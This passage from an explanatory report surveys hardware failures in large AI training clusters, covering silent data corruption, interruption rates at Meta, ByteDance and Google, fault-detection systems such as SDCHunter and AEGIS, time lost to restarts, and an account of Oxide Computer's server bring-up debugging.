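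Errors did the most harm in the first token (word or piece of a word) of the output, because in a multiple-choice test that token is usually the answer. Calculation errors there lowered one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0 to 79.4 percent, while errors later in the output had no effect. Errors in the last three or four layers also did more harm, since few calculations remained to absorb them. In longer answers, each token depends on those before it, so one error can corrupt the rest, as *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) also points out. A flipped parameter stays wrong for the whole answer, and on mathematics and programming tests it did more harm than a single wrong calculation.

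Of the formats that Huang and colleagues compared, integers recovered best and bfloat16 worst, with float16 in between. This ranking is consistent with the arithmetic of exponent bits, and with the training results if a crash counts as harm. They also tested a 41.9-billion-parameter model divided into many sub-networks, called experts. The model used only 20 to 30 percent of its experts on these tests, so many flipped parameters had no effect. Generating the first token twice and comparing the results caught 82 percent of harmful errors in the early stages of an answer and delayed the start of the output by about 3 percent.

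Average accuracy can hide rare collapses. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits of the main parameters of a 125-million-parameter model, about 200,000 bits per trial. Most of the damaged models still worked almost normally, but 26 failed badly. In some of those, one of the flipped bits was enough on its own to cause the failure.

### From small models to frontier runs

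None of these training experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3 405B. They lasted thousands of steps, while a frontier run can last far longer. Some results should still apply to larger models because the arithmetic is the same at any size. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 always gives about 10³⁸, and an infinite norm always wipes out the gradient. Averaging over thousands of chips dilutes a moderate error far more than averaging over 16 does, but 10³⁸ divided by 16,000 is still about 10³⁴.

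Real faults are usually much rarer than the injected ones. If a training step takes ten seconds, a chip that makes one error in 1,200 hours, like Google's median defective processor, would corrupt about one step in 430,000, and 16 such chips together would corrupt about one in 27,000. The small models showed no measurable harm from errors in one step in 1,000. The greater dangers are the occasional chip that makes errors constantly, like the worst machines in Ma and colleagues' study, and the rare error large enough to do damage on its own.

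It is unclear whether larger models are more fragile. In Tyagi and colleagues' float16 runs, 13.8 percent of the larger models finished with altered perplexity, compared with 11.0 percent of the smaller ones, and in Amazon's experiments only the widest model produced NaNs. But in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose no more in the 1.3-billion-parameter model than in the 60-million-parameter one. Short runs also provide little evidence about slow drift. A defect with no visible effect on the loss after 2,500 steps could still matter over several hundred thousand, and nobody has published a controlled experiment of that length on a frontier-sized model.

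## Fleet records: how often large AI clusters fail or miscalculate

The best evidence of how often working machines make errors comes from companies that run thousands of chips for months. Their counts of crashes are fairly complete because a crash is hard to miss, but they can count only the silent errors they have found a way to detect.

### Early reports on miscalculating processors

Operators first reported silent errors in CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described fleeting computational errors at Google that manufacturing tests had not caught, and put the frequency at a few bad cores per several thousand machines. Facebook's paper on core 59, published the same year, reported hundreds of bad CPUs among hundreds of thousands of machines.

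The first precise figure came from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million CPUs over 32 months and found that 361 per million corrupted data. This rate is near the low end of the range that Google later published for its own platforms. It varied from 8 to 930 per million among nine chip designs, and newer designs were no better.

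About 90 percent of Alibaba's faulty CPUs failed a test before they entered service. Almost two thirds of the faulty CPUs passed the tests after delivery and failed only in a later round, when staff reinstalled the system software. Some CPUs passed every round and still corrupted customers' data, so the true fault rate is higher than the measured 3.61 per 10,000 CPUs.

### Interruptions in training runs

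The usual baseline for accelerator failures is Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned, such as for maintenance, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time training.

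Unexpected interruptions in this run came every 3.1 hours, and those that Meta blamed on hardware came about every 4 hours. The often-quoted figure of 2.7 or 2.78 hours between failures is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones, though *TrainMover* (2024) gives it as the mean time to failure and Zheng and colleagues give it as the time between hardware failures.

Meta has since published figures for a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the job was interrupted every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than Llama 3's training run on a cluster half the size. The larger cluster spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

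Clusters of different sizes are easier to compare by GPU-hours per interruption, which is the number of GPUs multiplied by the average time between interruptions. The table includes OPT-175B, an older Meta model whose restarts *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes, and a typical 1,024-GPU job at Meta, from *TrainMover*. The figures for the B200, a newer NVIDIA accelerator, come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a Korean cluster.

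| Job or cluster | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| Typical Meta job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Korean cluster | 504 B200 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

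Meta's interruptions per GPU fell to about a sixth between OPT-175B and the 32,000-GPU job. Some of that drop may reflect differences in what each team counted, but Salpekar and colleagues also describe real improvements. Faulty arithmetic in GPUs used to be the most common cause of interruptions. It fell to fourth place, causing 50 of 678 interruptions, after engineers fixed particular problems and began removing malfunctioning GPUs sooner.

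The B200 figure is too uncertain to show whether newer accelerators fail more often. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days, and a count that small is consistent with about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours per failure. Five of the 17 were in a miscellaneous category that includes slow performance, so some of them might not have stopped a job.

Memory is now the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's large job, with 155. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. Each H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 had 40, so the rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher. The second most common cause of interruptions was devices on the PCIe connection, which links a server's processor to its GPUs and drives. Many of those failures came from a firmware bug in solid-state drives, so some of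 what operators record as hardware failure is faulty software inside a device.

Restarting a job sometimes resolves a failure without any repair. *Leto* cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent. Failures that do need repair can be slow to fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month, often badly enough to go back to the vendor.

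### The disputed rate at 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole cluster would take up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. That would be close to a practical ceiling for any job that must stop completely when one part fails.

But the figure doesn't follow from the paper's data. At the failure rate measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes, and restarts of the same length would leave 80 percent of the time for training. The paper calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and does not explain why the rate per GPU would nearly triple. Some of the difference could arise because a newly built cluster may have more weak parts, or because a cluster that spans several buildings needs more network equipment.

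Other estimates fall in between. Lablup cites one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is what the Llama 3 rate would give. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that network links alone would stop a job of that size in less than half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years divided by 100,000 is indeed 26 minutes, but the five years is an assumption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes a much lower failure rate measured by Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail in a month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours. Links also seem to be a minor problem at Meta, where switches and cables caused only 36 of the 678 recorded interruptions.

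### Parts that slow down

Some parts keep working but become slow, and one slow GPU can hold up a whole training job. Counts of interruptions don't include these slowdowns. Operators of the Korean cluster sometimes excluded servers from jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. At least two of the three were repeatedly excluded because training ran slowly on them. Operators sometimes excluded servers as a precaution, so the number of exclusions isn't a direct count of defects.

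Estimates of the time lost to slowdowns vary with what researchers count. Lablup cites one study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59 percent of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow parts and finished about 35 percent late on average. In another study, slow workers affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours, but mostly because work was divided unevenly and the software paused. Slow hardware is common in large clusters, though nobody has cleanly separated the delays it causes from those caused by badly balanced software.

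### How often GPUs make silent errors

Until recently, most figures for silent errors in AI training came from jobs that had visibly gone wrong. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, as Tyagi and colleagues note. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions involved corrupted data or numerical failures such as NaNs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped above 10 million.

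Lei and colleagues have better data because their software checked calculations while ByteDance's models trained, rather than after a failure. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as an unexpected NaN, so an operator who relied on visible failures would have missed the other 15.

Eighteen detected incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have about 1.2 a day. For 16,000 GPUs the interval is five days, close to the three days that Google's figures for defective processors imply. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would also have at least 20 visible interruptions for every silent incident, so visible interruptions account for most of the lost time.

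With only 18 incidents, chance alone could put the true interval for 10,000 GPUs anywhere between about 5 and 14 days. There are also two known biases, which work in opposite directions:

- The software missed some errors, which makes the estimate too low. To save time it checked only a sample of some calculations, and it did not cover every part of the model. Other tests and crash investigations turned up one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part that the software did not check.
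- ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as it found them, which makes the average too high for a cluster that has already been cleaned up. The software found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second. At the later rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 15 days.

The drop from 13 to 5 might be partly luck. If the rate had stayed constant, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten.

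One incident may include many wrong numbers, since a faulty GPU can keep making errors until someone removes it. The records also don't show how much harm the 15 invisible incidents would have done if nobody had noticed them.

All the faults that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same GPUs, at intervals from seconds to days, so none was a one-off error in a healthy chip. They call these faults permanent, though most were intermittent in the usual sense. If cosmic rays affect GPUs about as much as proton tests of Google's TPUs suggest, they should have caused three or four silent errors in 35 million GPU-hours. Either that estimate is too high or the software missed the errors. Meta also considers defects the greater danger. It puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips in sound hardware.

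### What sets off an error

Errors from defective GPUs can be very hard to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and repeated the training work that had first raised suspicion. The error rates ranged from one on every repetition to one in about 100 million. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰. In 920,000 repetitions, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

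Whether a GPU made errors often depended on the operation it was running. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues found wrong numbers in a regular pattern, usually four in a row, and traced them to a single block of the chip. The block's matrix circuits gave wrong answers, but its ordinary arithmetic circuits gave the right ones for the same inputs. Only about a sixth of the GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study made their first detected error in a standard matrix multiplication. Others made theirs in attention, normalization, or moving data to the right place in memory.

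Errors also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. Three gave wrong results in the 32-bit format and three in the 64-bit format, but all four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, the 16-bit formats used for most training computation. The researchers suggest that circuits for longer numbers are larger and so have more places for a fault. Four GPUs are too few to show that bfloat16 is safe, and the faulty matrix circuits reported by Lei and colleagues were using it.

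Even in one format, some GPUs failed only on inputs in certain ranges, so a GPU can pass a standard test and still fail on a real model. Errors on one GPU were typically smaller than 0.001, while those on another averaged in the thousands or more.

Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in clock speed, temperature limits, performance counters or hardware error reports, so ordinary monitoring gave no warning. Tests that used real training work exposed 10 of the 23 defective GPUs, and the other 13 interrupted actual training jobs. That is a much larger share of visible failures than Lei and colleagues found, probably because engineers often began looking for a bad GPU only after a job had failed.

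When a fault did cause a visible failure, it usually looked like a software bug. In one case, a GPU made an error while preparing to divide words among a model's experts. The program crashed several lines later, at a correct instruction, because two tables no longer matched in size. In another case, engineers started training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps, and stayed normal in the other four. A software bug would normally have caused a jump at the same step every time. Engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

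### Defective from the start or worn out

Researchers disagree about whether most of these chips leave the factory defective or deteriorate in use. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for the field, lists both as possible causes, along with small differences in timing between chips. Mitra and colleagues at Google emphasize defects that factory tests miss. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, because of when the errors first appeared:

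| When the first silent error appeared | Share of defective GPUs |
|---|---|
| During burn-in, before deployment | 25% |
| Within two months of deployment | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

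The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Forty percent of 23 is only about nine GPUs, and Zheng and colleagues do not say how many GPUs were in service at each age. Each date is when someone first detected an error, which may be long after the flaw arose. A GPU that fails only on rare inputs could be defective from its first day and go unnoticed for a year, until a new model uses those inputs. The rising error rates are better evidence, because a GPU whose defect is not changing should not make more errors on the same work. Google's returned chips also suggest that some defects develop later, since 29 percent failed tests they had passed when new.

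Other records fit manufacturing defects better than ageing. Alibaba found nine tenths of its faulty CPUs before they entered service. The fall from 13 incidents to 5 in Lei and colleagues' data, if real, suggests that ByteDance gradually removed a limited stock of bad GPUs, whereas ageing should keep producing new ones. But CPUs in a cloud service may run under lighter loads than GPUs in training, and the ByteDance data may cover too short a period to show much wear.

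The two explanations are compatible, since a year of heavy use could push a circuit that was already slow when new past its timing limit. Either way, a GPU that passes a test on arrival may compute incorrectly a year later. Restarting a faulty GPU can also hide the fault. Lei and colleagues rebooted one with a known memory fault, and it immediately passed every test. A month later it was corrupting data again.

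### Whether protected memory can be a source

The two ByteDance teams also disagree about whether memory is a source of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues state that it is not, because error-correcting codes protect both CPU and GPU memory. Lei and colleagues report a case in which a GPU stored a 32-bit number during the forward pass and read it back during the backward pass with one bit changed. The error-correcting code neither corrected nor reported the change.

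Lei and colleagues attribute the error to the GPU's stacked memory and suspect that the memory's error correction failed. The bit may instead have changed on its way to or from the memory, at a point the error-correcting code did not cover. In either case, error correction does not guarantee that a GPU will read back the number it stored.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined in detail, one had a memory fault of this kind and the other seven had calculation faults. Memory causes many more of the failures that operators can see, because the error-correcting code usually flags errors it cannot repair, and the job then stops.

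## Field trials of detection and recovery

A cluster operator can limit the harm from faults by removing bad machines early and restarting interrupted jobs quickly. A dead GPU is easy to find because it stops responding, but one that miscalculates looks healthy, and standard diagnostic tests miss many such GPUs.

### What the standard tests catch

Three papers from ByteDance give very different figures for how many defective GPUs these tests find. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught 70 percent. Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of offline test on GPUs they had confirmed as defective. Hardware diagnostics caught 30 percent, a stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20 percent, and a program that searches for inputs likely to expose errors caught 37.5 percent. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's tests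 for hours on eight faulty machines and identified only two as faulty.

Selection probably explains most of the difference. Suppose a company buys 100 defective GPUs among many good ones, and a test catches 70 of them before they enter service. The same test will catch few or none of the other 30, although it is as good as before. ByteDance stress-tests every GPU before training, and all eight of Lei and colleagues' machines had passed. Most of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied first showed errors after deployment, so many had probably passed earlier tests too.

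Chance is a less likely explanation, since a test that caught 70 percent of faulty machines would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1 percent of the time. But Wan and colleagues don't say how many GPUs their figure is based on or how they chose them, so the figure may be too high. In any case, the lower figures are more relevant to someone running a training job, because the GPUs in the job have already passed the tests.

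Some faults are also too rare for a short test to catch reliably. If a GPU makes an error once in 100 million repetitions of a task, a test that repeats the task a million times has a 1 percent chance of catching it. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a fixed-length stress test to decide whether to accept a GPU.

Meta keeps testing its machines after putting them into service. Its thorough tests run during maintenance and take 45 to 60 days to cover every machine, while shorter ones run alongside ordinary work and cover them all within days. A third method, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores on which programs fail in unusual ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent, but when Zheng and colleagues tried it on their defective GPUs, it caught only 17.5 percent of them. The method relies on visible failures,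 which a miscalculating GPU may not produce until long after the first error.

Existing test programs can also catch more faults with checks on individual instructions as they run. ITHICA, a method from Stanford and Google, adds this kind of checking. In trials on more than 3,000 CPU servers, it found 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks did, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

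### Replaying the job that went wrong

Zheng and colleagues built a system called SDCHunter that uses the disrupted training job itself as the test, since the job contains the operations and numbers that set off the error. Engineers start it when they notice something odd, such as a jump in loss. It works in four steps:

1. It makes training deterministic by fixing the random seeds, the order of additions inside each GPU and the order in which GPUs combine their results. These settings also apply during normal training, so a replay can repeat exactly what happened the first time.
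2. It divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model, and has both train on the same data from a recent checkpoint.
3. It compares the two halves. A large model's layers are divided into stages on different machines, and each stage passes its results to the next. At each of these boundaries, the software computes a hash, a short number that will almost certainly change if any of the data change. Different hashes reveal a fault in one of the halves, and a third copy on spare machines can show which. Engineers then remove the suspect group and restart the job.
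4. It replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time comparing hashes layer by layer. The first difference identifies the faulty GPU and the operation that went wrong. Repeated replays then confirm the result.

A smaller test job would use fewer GPUs, but it might not reproduce the error, and its results could differ even without a fault. When the researchers ran the same training on 64 and on 128 healthy GPUs, the two losses differed by more than those of a healthy and a faulty 64-GPU run. SDCHunter therefore changes only the number of copies of the model. Meta sometimes looks for a faulty machine by repeating training on smaller and smaller clusters. This can work when the symptom is a NaN, but Meta acknowledges that success varies when the errors are subtler.

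Deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent, partly because engineers could also use exact replays to find software bugs.

SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. The affected job can resume within an hour. Identifying the exact GPU used to take days and now takes engineers less than an hour of offline work. These times probably apply to GPUs that fail fairly often, because the first replay lasts fewer than 100 steps. A GPU that fails in one step in 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of failing during that replay.

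One reason for building SDCHunter was the amount of computing needed to find rare faults. In the older method that Wan and colleagues describe, engineers might divide 24 machines into six groups of four and run a shortened job on each group. They then regroup the machines so that no two stay together, and repeat the test. The faulty machine is the only one that belongs to both failing groups. The method works only if the fault appears in both tests. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using this method to find a GPU that fails once in 10,000 replays would take almost as much computing as three full training runs.

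SDCHunter caught all the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues had confirmed, but this is weak evidence of how few it misses, because the count leaves out any defective GPUs that nobody had found. In a better test, they deliberately corrupted numbers during training. SDCHunter caught 91 percent of these errors, after an average of three steps, while watching the loss caught only 16 percent, after an average of 127 steps.

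### When checking hides the fault

More detailed checks take more time and can make a fault harder to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues found that computing hashes only when GPUs communicate added 4.3 percent to the running time, and computing them after every layer added 36.6 percent. Computing them after every kernel, a small program that carries out an individual operation, added 683.9 percent, so a one-hour replay would take nearly eight hours.

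Two defective GPUs made fewer errors under heavy monitoring than without it, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred in the original run. The researchers think the extra work of monitoring changed the timing of operations inside the chips. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect on one of their defective machines. A clean result from a heavily monitored GPU is therefore weak evidence that the GPU is healthy. SDCHunter's detailed replay has the same weakness, although it slows only a small group of machines.

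### Checks that run all the time

SDCHunter runs only after a symptom appears, but 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance caused no visible failure. Their system, AEGIS, checks calculations during training. It immediately runs a check that needs little computation and, if the result looks suspicious, saves just enough data to repeat the calculation later. For some matrix multiplications, one row of the input and one row of the output are enough, because the model's parameters are still in memory. The GPU repeats the calculation when it would otherwise be idle, waiting for results from another stage.

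One kind of check compares row and column sums in float32. The other compares results that the GPU already computes twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass, and AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions. This method caught 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covered more kinds of operation and partly because AEGIS ran the sum checks on only a sample of calculations. It would miss a fault that produced an identical error both times, but all the faults that the researchers observed were intermittent.

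AEGIS slowed production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 percent. Without sampling, the slowdown averaged 2.35 percent in tests on 128 to 1,024 GPUs and did not grow with the number of GPUs.

The researchers know of only one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, but the replays and crash investigations they used to look for others can also miss rare faults. In a comparison on eight faulty machines, AEGIS found all eight and the vendor's tests found two. That comparison probably favours AEGIS, since the machines had already corrupted training and AEGIS may have been the first to expose them.

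Before reporting an error, AEGIS confirms it by repeating the calculation or comparing fingerprints. It also issues unconfirmed warnings when one GPU's sums are far more inconsistent than those of other GPUs doing the same operation. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and 6 came from a single GPU that looked suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and were probably false alarms. The last is unexplained. Even a confirmed mismatch is not always caused by bad hardware. Engineers traced one to a software bug that had overwritten memory.

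Google accepts many more false alarms because its first check is quick. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report by Google's Gemini team, describes software that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. The software repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed hardware errors, or about one error per 6,700 steps. This method cut the time needed to find a faulty chip from many hours to a few minutes. Like SDCHunter, it can catch only errors that produce a noticeable symptom.

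Google has since built checks into the chip itself. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in the Ironwood TPU that repeats a random sample of calculations during idle moments. It runs each one on a neighbouring circuit, so it can catch a circuit that makes the same mistake every time. The unit covers the chip's vector arithmetic, and a separate self-test covers the matrix circuits. Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed and say that the repeats have exposed defective chips that every other test missed, but don't say how many.

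### Replacing machines and resuming work

Once a job has stopped, finding the exact cause can take longer than replacing every machine that might be responsible. ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues describe, immediately removes a machine with a clear fault, such as a missing GPU. If a job freezes without an error message, the software compares what each machine was doing to find any that stopped at a different point from the rest. It then removes the whole group that contains them. In a 9,600-GPU job, a group might contain eight machines, only one or two of them faulty. Removing six or seven healthy machines out of 1,200 wastes less computing time than keeping the others idle during a long investigation.

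Problems with obvious causes now take little time to resolve. In two large jobs, ByteRobust took 10 seconds to handle a GPU memory error and an average of 93 seconds for errors reported by NVIDIA's GPU software. NaNs took longer, an average of 71 minutes, because they can come from bad data, a software bug or a miscalculating GPU. Meta has a similar tool for jobs that freeze. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases.

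ByteRobust keeps spare machines switched on with the training software already loaded. It needs few spares because several machines rarely fail at once. Wan and colleagues calculate that two spares are enough for 128 machines, and four for 1,024, at least 99 percent of the time. Their calculation assumes that machines fail independently. If a failed network switch cuts off 32 machines at once, four spares are not enough, and the job has to wait for more.

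Fast checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure. ByteRobust saves one after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It copies the model's state into ordinary server memory while the GPUs keep working. Each machine also stores a second copy on another machine, chosen so that the software won't remove both as part of the same group. After a failure, the job loses only about one step of training, and most of the remaining delay comes from restarting it.

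Google makes its TPUs easier to replace by grouping them into cubes of 64 and connecting the cubes through switches with tiny movable mirrors. If a cube fails, the mirrors redirect its light signals to a spare. An Ironwood system has 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes left over. Without the switches, every machine in a job's fixed block would have to work at the same time. A 2,048-chip job uses 512 host computers, and if each were available 99.9 percent of the time, all 512 would be available at once only 60 percent of the time.

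### How much time goes to useful work

Operators summarize the effect of all these measures as the share of a job's running time spent making progress, sometimes called goodput. The table includes two estimates by Salpekar and colleagues for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

| Job | Accelerators | Share of time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | Large fleet of TPU v4s | 97% | Reported |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% | Reported |
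| Meta | 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Reported |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93% | Reported |
| Meta, restarting every machine | 100,000 GPUs | 44% | Calculated |
| Meta, restarting only the affected part | 100,000 GPUs | 80% | Calculated |

The reported figures come from companies describing their own systems, and the companies don't all measure the same things. For Gemini 2.5, 93.4 percent is the share of time the chips spent computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks, so the chips spent about 89 percent of the time making new progress. The companies don't count spare machines as a loss in any of these figures, though the 16 spare cubes in Google's example are 11 percent of the system. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer* page advertises "up to 97%" for a newer TPU, but this is a sales claim, not a record of a particular job.

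Even so, better recovery can make a large difference. According to *Gemini* (2023), the share of time that Google's largest training job spent on useful work rose from 85 to 97 percent after engineers began restoring the model's state after failures from a copy in other machines' memory instead of from a checkpoint in storage.

With Gemini 2.5, the job could also continue on the remaining chips, at about 97 percent of full speed, while a failed group recovered. Hardware failures interrupted the job several times an hour, and each interruption stopped it for tens of seconds instead of at least ten minutes. At four interruptions an hour, ten-minute stops would take up two thirds of the time, while 30-second stops would take up about 3 percent. The job lost about as much time again in rare cases where this kind of recovery failed.

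### Whether the cost grows faster than the cluster

A cluster twice as large has about twice as many failures. If each failure stops the whole job for the same length of time, the larger cluster loses twice the share of its time and four times as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours lost to failures therefore grow faster than the cluster unless recovery becomes faster.

Full restarts take longer with more GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At ByteDance, scheduling a full restart took 454 seconds with 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds with 16,384. Meta lost 3 to 5 percent of its time on 32,000 GPUs to failures. On 100,000 GPUs, full restarts would raise the loss to between 20 and 56 percent, depending on which estimate of the failure rate is right.

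Salpekar and colleagues restart only part of the cluster after a failure. They divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model, and when one group fails, the other 11 continue. The failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one. It contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, which leaves it with the same parameters as the others at the end of the step. The model trains on less data in steps where a group is missing, but in tests on 256 GPUs this had no lasting effect on its quality, even when three groups failed at once.

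The researchers tried this once, briefly, on 98,000 GPUs. All the machines stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The estimate of 80 percent useful time assumes that each failure stops the machines for only three minutes in total, which is about what would remain after two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. With the measured delays and a failure every 18 minutes, the useful share would be about 72 percent. If failures came every 50 minutes, as the data from the smaller cluster imply, it would be about 90 percent.

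Partial restarts slow the growth in lost time but do not stop it, because each failure still briefly halts every machine. Larger clusters may also need to duplicate some of their work. *SPARe* (2026) combines duplicated work with checkpoints and reports a 40 to 50 percent improvement in training time over other methods. That figure is a forecast based on assumed values for a cluster of 600,000 H100s.

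## Case histories of electrical and chemical debugging

Replacing a faulty machine keeps a cluster running, but it doesn't help if every copy has the same flaw. The makers of a new computer face this problem during bring-up, when they try to get a newly made board to run for the first time. They have no working board to compare it with, and a failure may come from a chip, the wiring, a component's firmware, or the measuring instruments.

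Oxide Computer, an American server company co-founded by Bryan Cantrill, has published an unusually detailed record of such failures. Cantrill summarized several of them in the 2023 talk, and the engineers involved have described two of them at length on the company's podcast.

### A processor that kept resetting

Oxide first applied power to its own server board in late 2021, as its engineers recount in Oxide and Friends' *Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2021). Before turning it on, they spent about two days checking the board with a meter. By the time they applied power, they and the manufacturer had found connectors installed backwards and parts the factory should have left off.

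Once they had dealt with these, the AMD processor completed its opening exchange of signals with the board. It should then have fetched its first instructions from a memory chip, but the wires to that chip showed no activity. After 1.25 seconds the processor reset and started again, and it repeated this endlessly.

The engineers suspected the power supply, because a processor may not start if its voltages arrive late or in the wrong order. Nathanael Huffman and Eric Aasen spent a couple of weeks testing boards in Huffman's home laboratory. AMD asked them to check a pin that lets a keyboard reset the processor. The documentation said they could leave it unconnected, so the board had no wire to it. Aasen soldered a wire slightly thicker than a human hair to the spring contact under the processor's socket, but controlling the pin made no difference.

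Meanwhile another engineer, Rick Altherr, removed about 40 components from a working reference board, which AMD supplies to companies that design their own boards, to see whether it would fail in the same way. It still started, which ruled out many of the differences between the two designs as the cause. Then someone dropped a probe on Oxide's powered test board and destroyed a chip, and the team had to repeat days of soldering on another board.

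They also found that one of the processor's 0.9-volt supplies dropped by 0.1 volts, well outside the specification, when the processor began to work. This seemed to fit all the evidence. Aasen added copper tape to the underside of the board to carry more current, and the supply became steady, but the processor kept resetting.

The useful clue came from someone at AMD, who recalled that a missing message could cause a reset loop. A modern processor adjusts its own supply by sending requests to a voltage regulator, which should send back a confirmation when the voltage reaches the requested level. Aasen captured the traffic between the two and saw that the regulator set the voltage correctly and reported its current and temperature, but never sent the confirmation. The supply had done very well on AMD's power tester, which plugs into the socket in place of the processor and measured the voltage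 but didn't check for the confirmation.

Renesas, the regulator's maker, supplied newer software, and the processor began to fetch code. The engineers then found that two data wires were swapped, fixed them, and had the machine running Oxide's own program the next day. It still did not respond to the keyboard, because two of the seven jumper wires in the test setup were broken inside.

Cantrill (2023), in *Intelligence is not enough*, says the search took several weeks and blames a bug in the regulator's firmware. In the 2021 account, the engineers also blame Renesas's configuration program, which had switched on only half of the feature. In both accounts the fault was in software, although it looked electrical and the engineers needed electrical measurements to find it.

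### A network card that needed two resets

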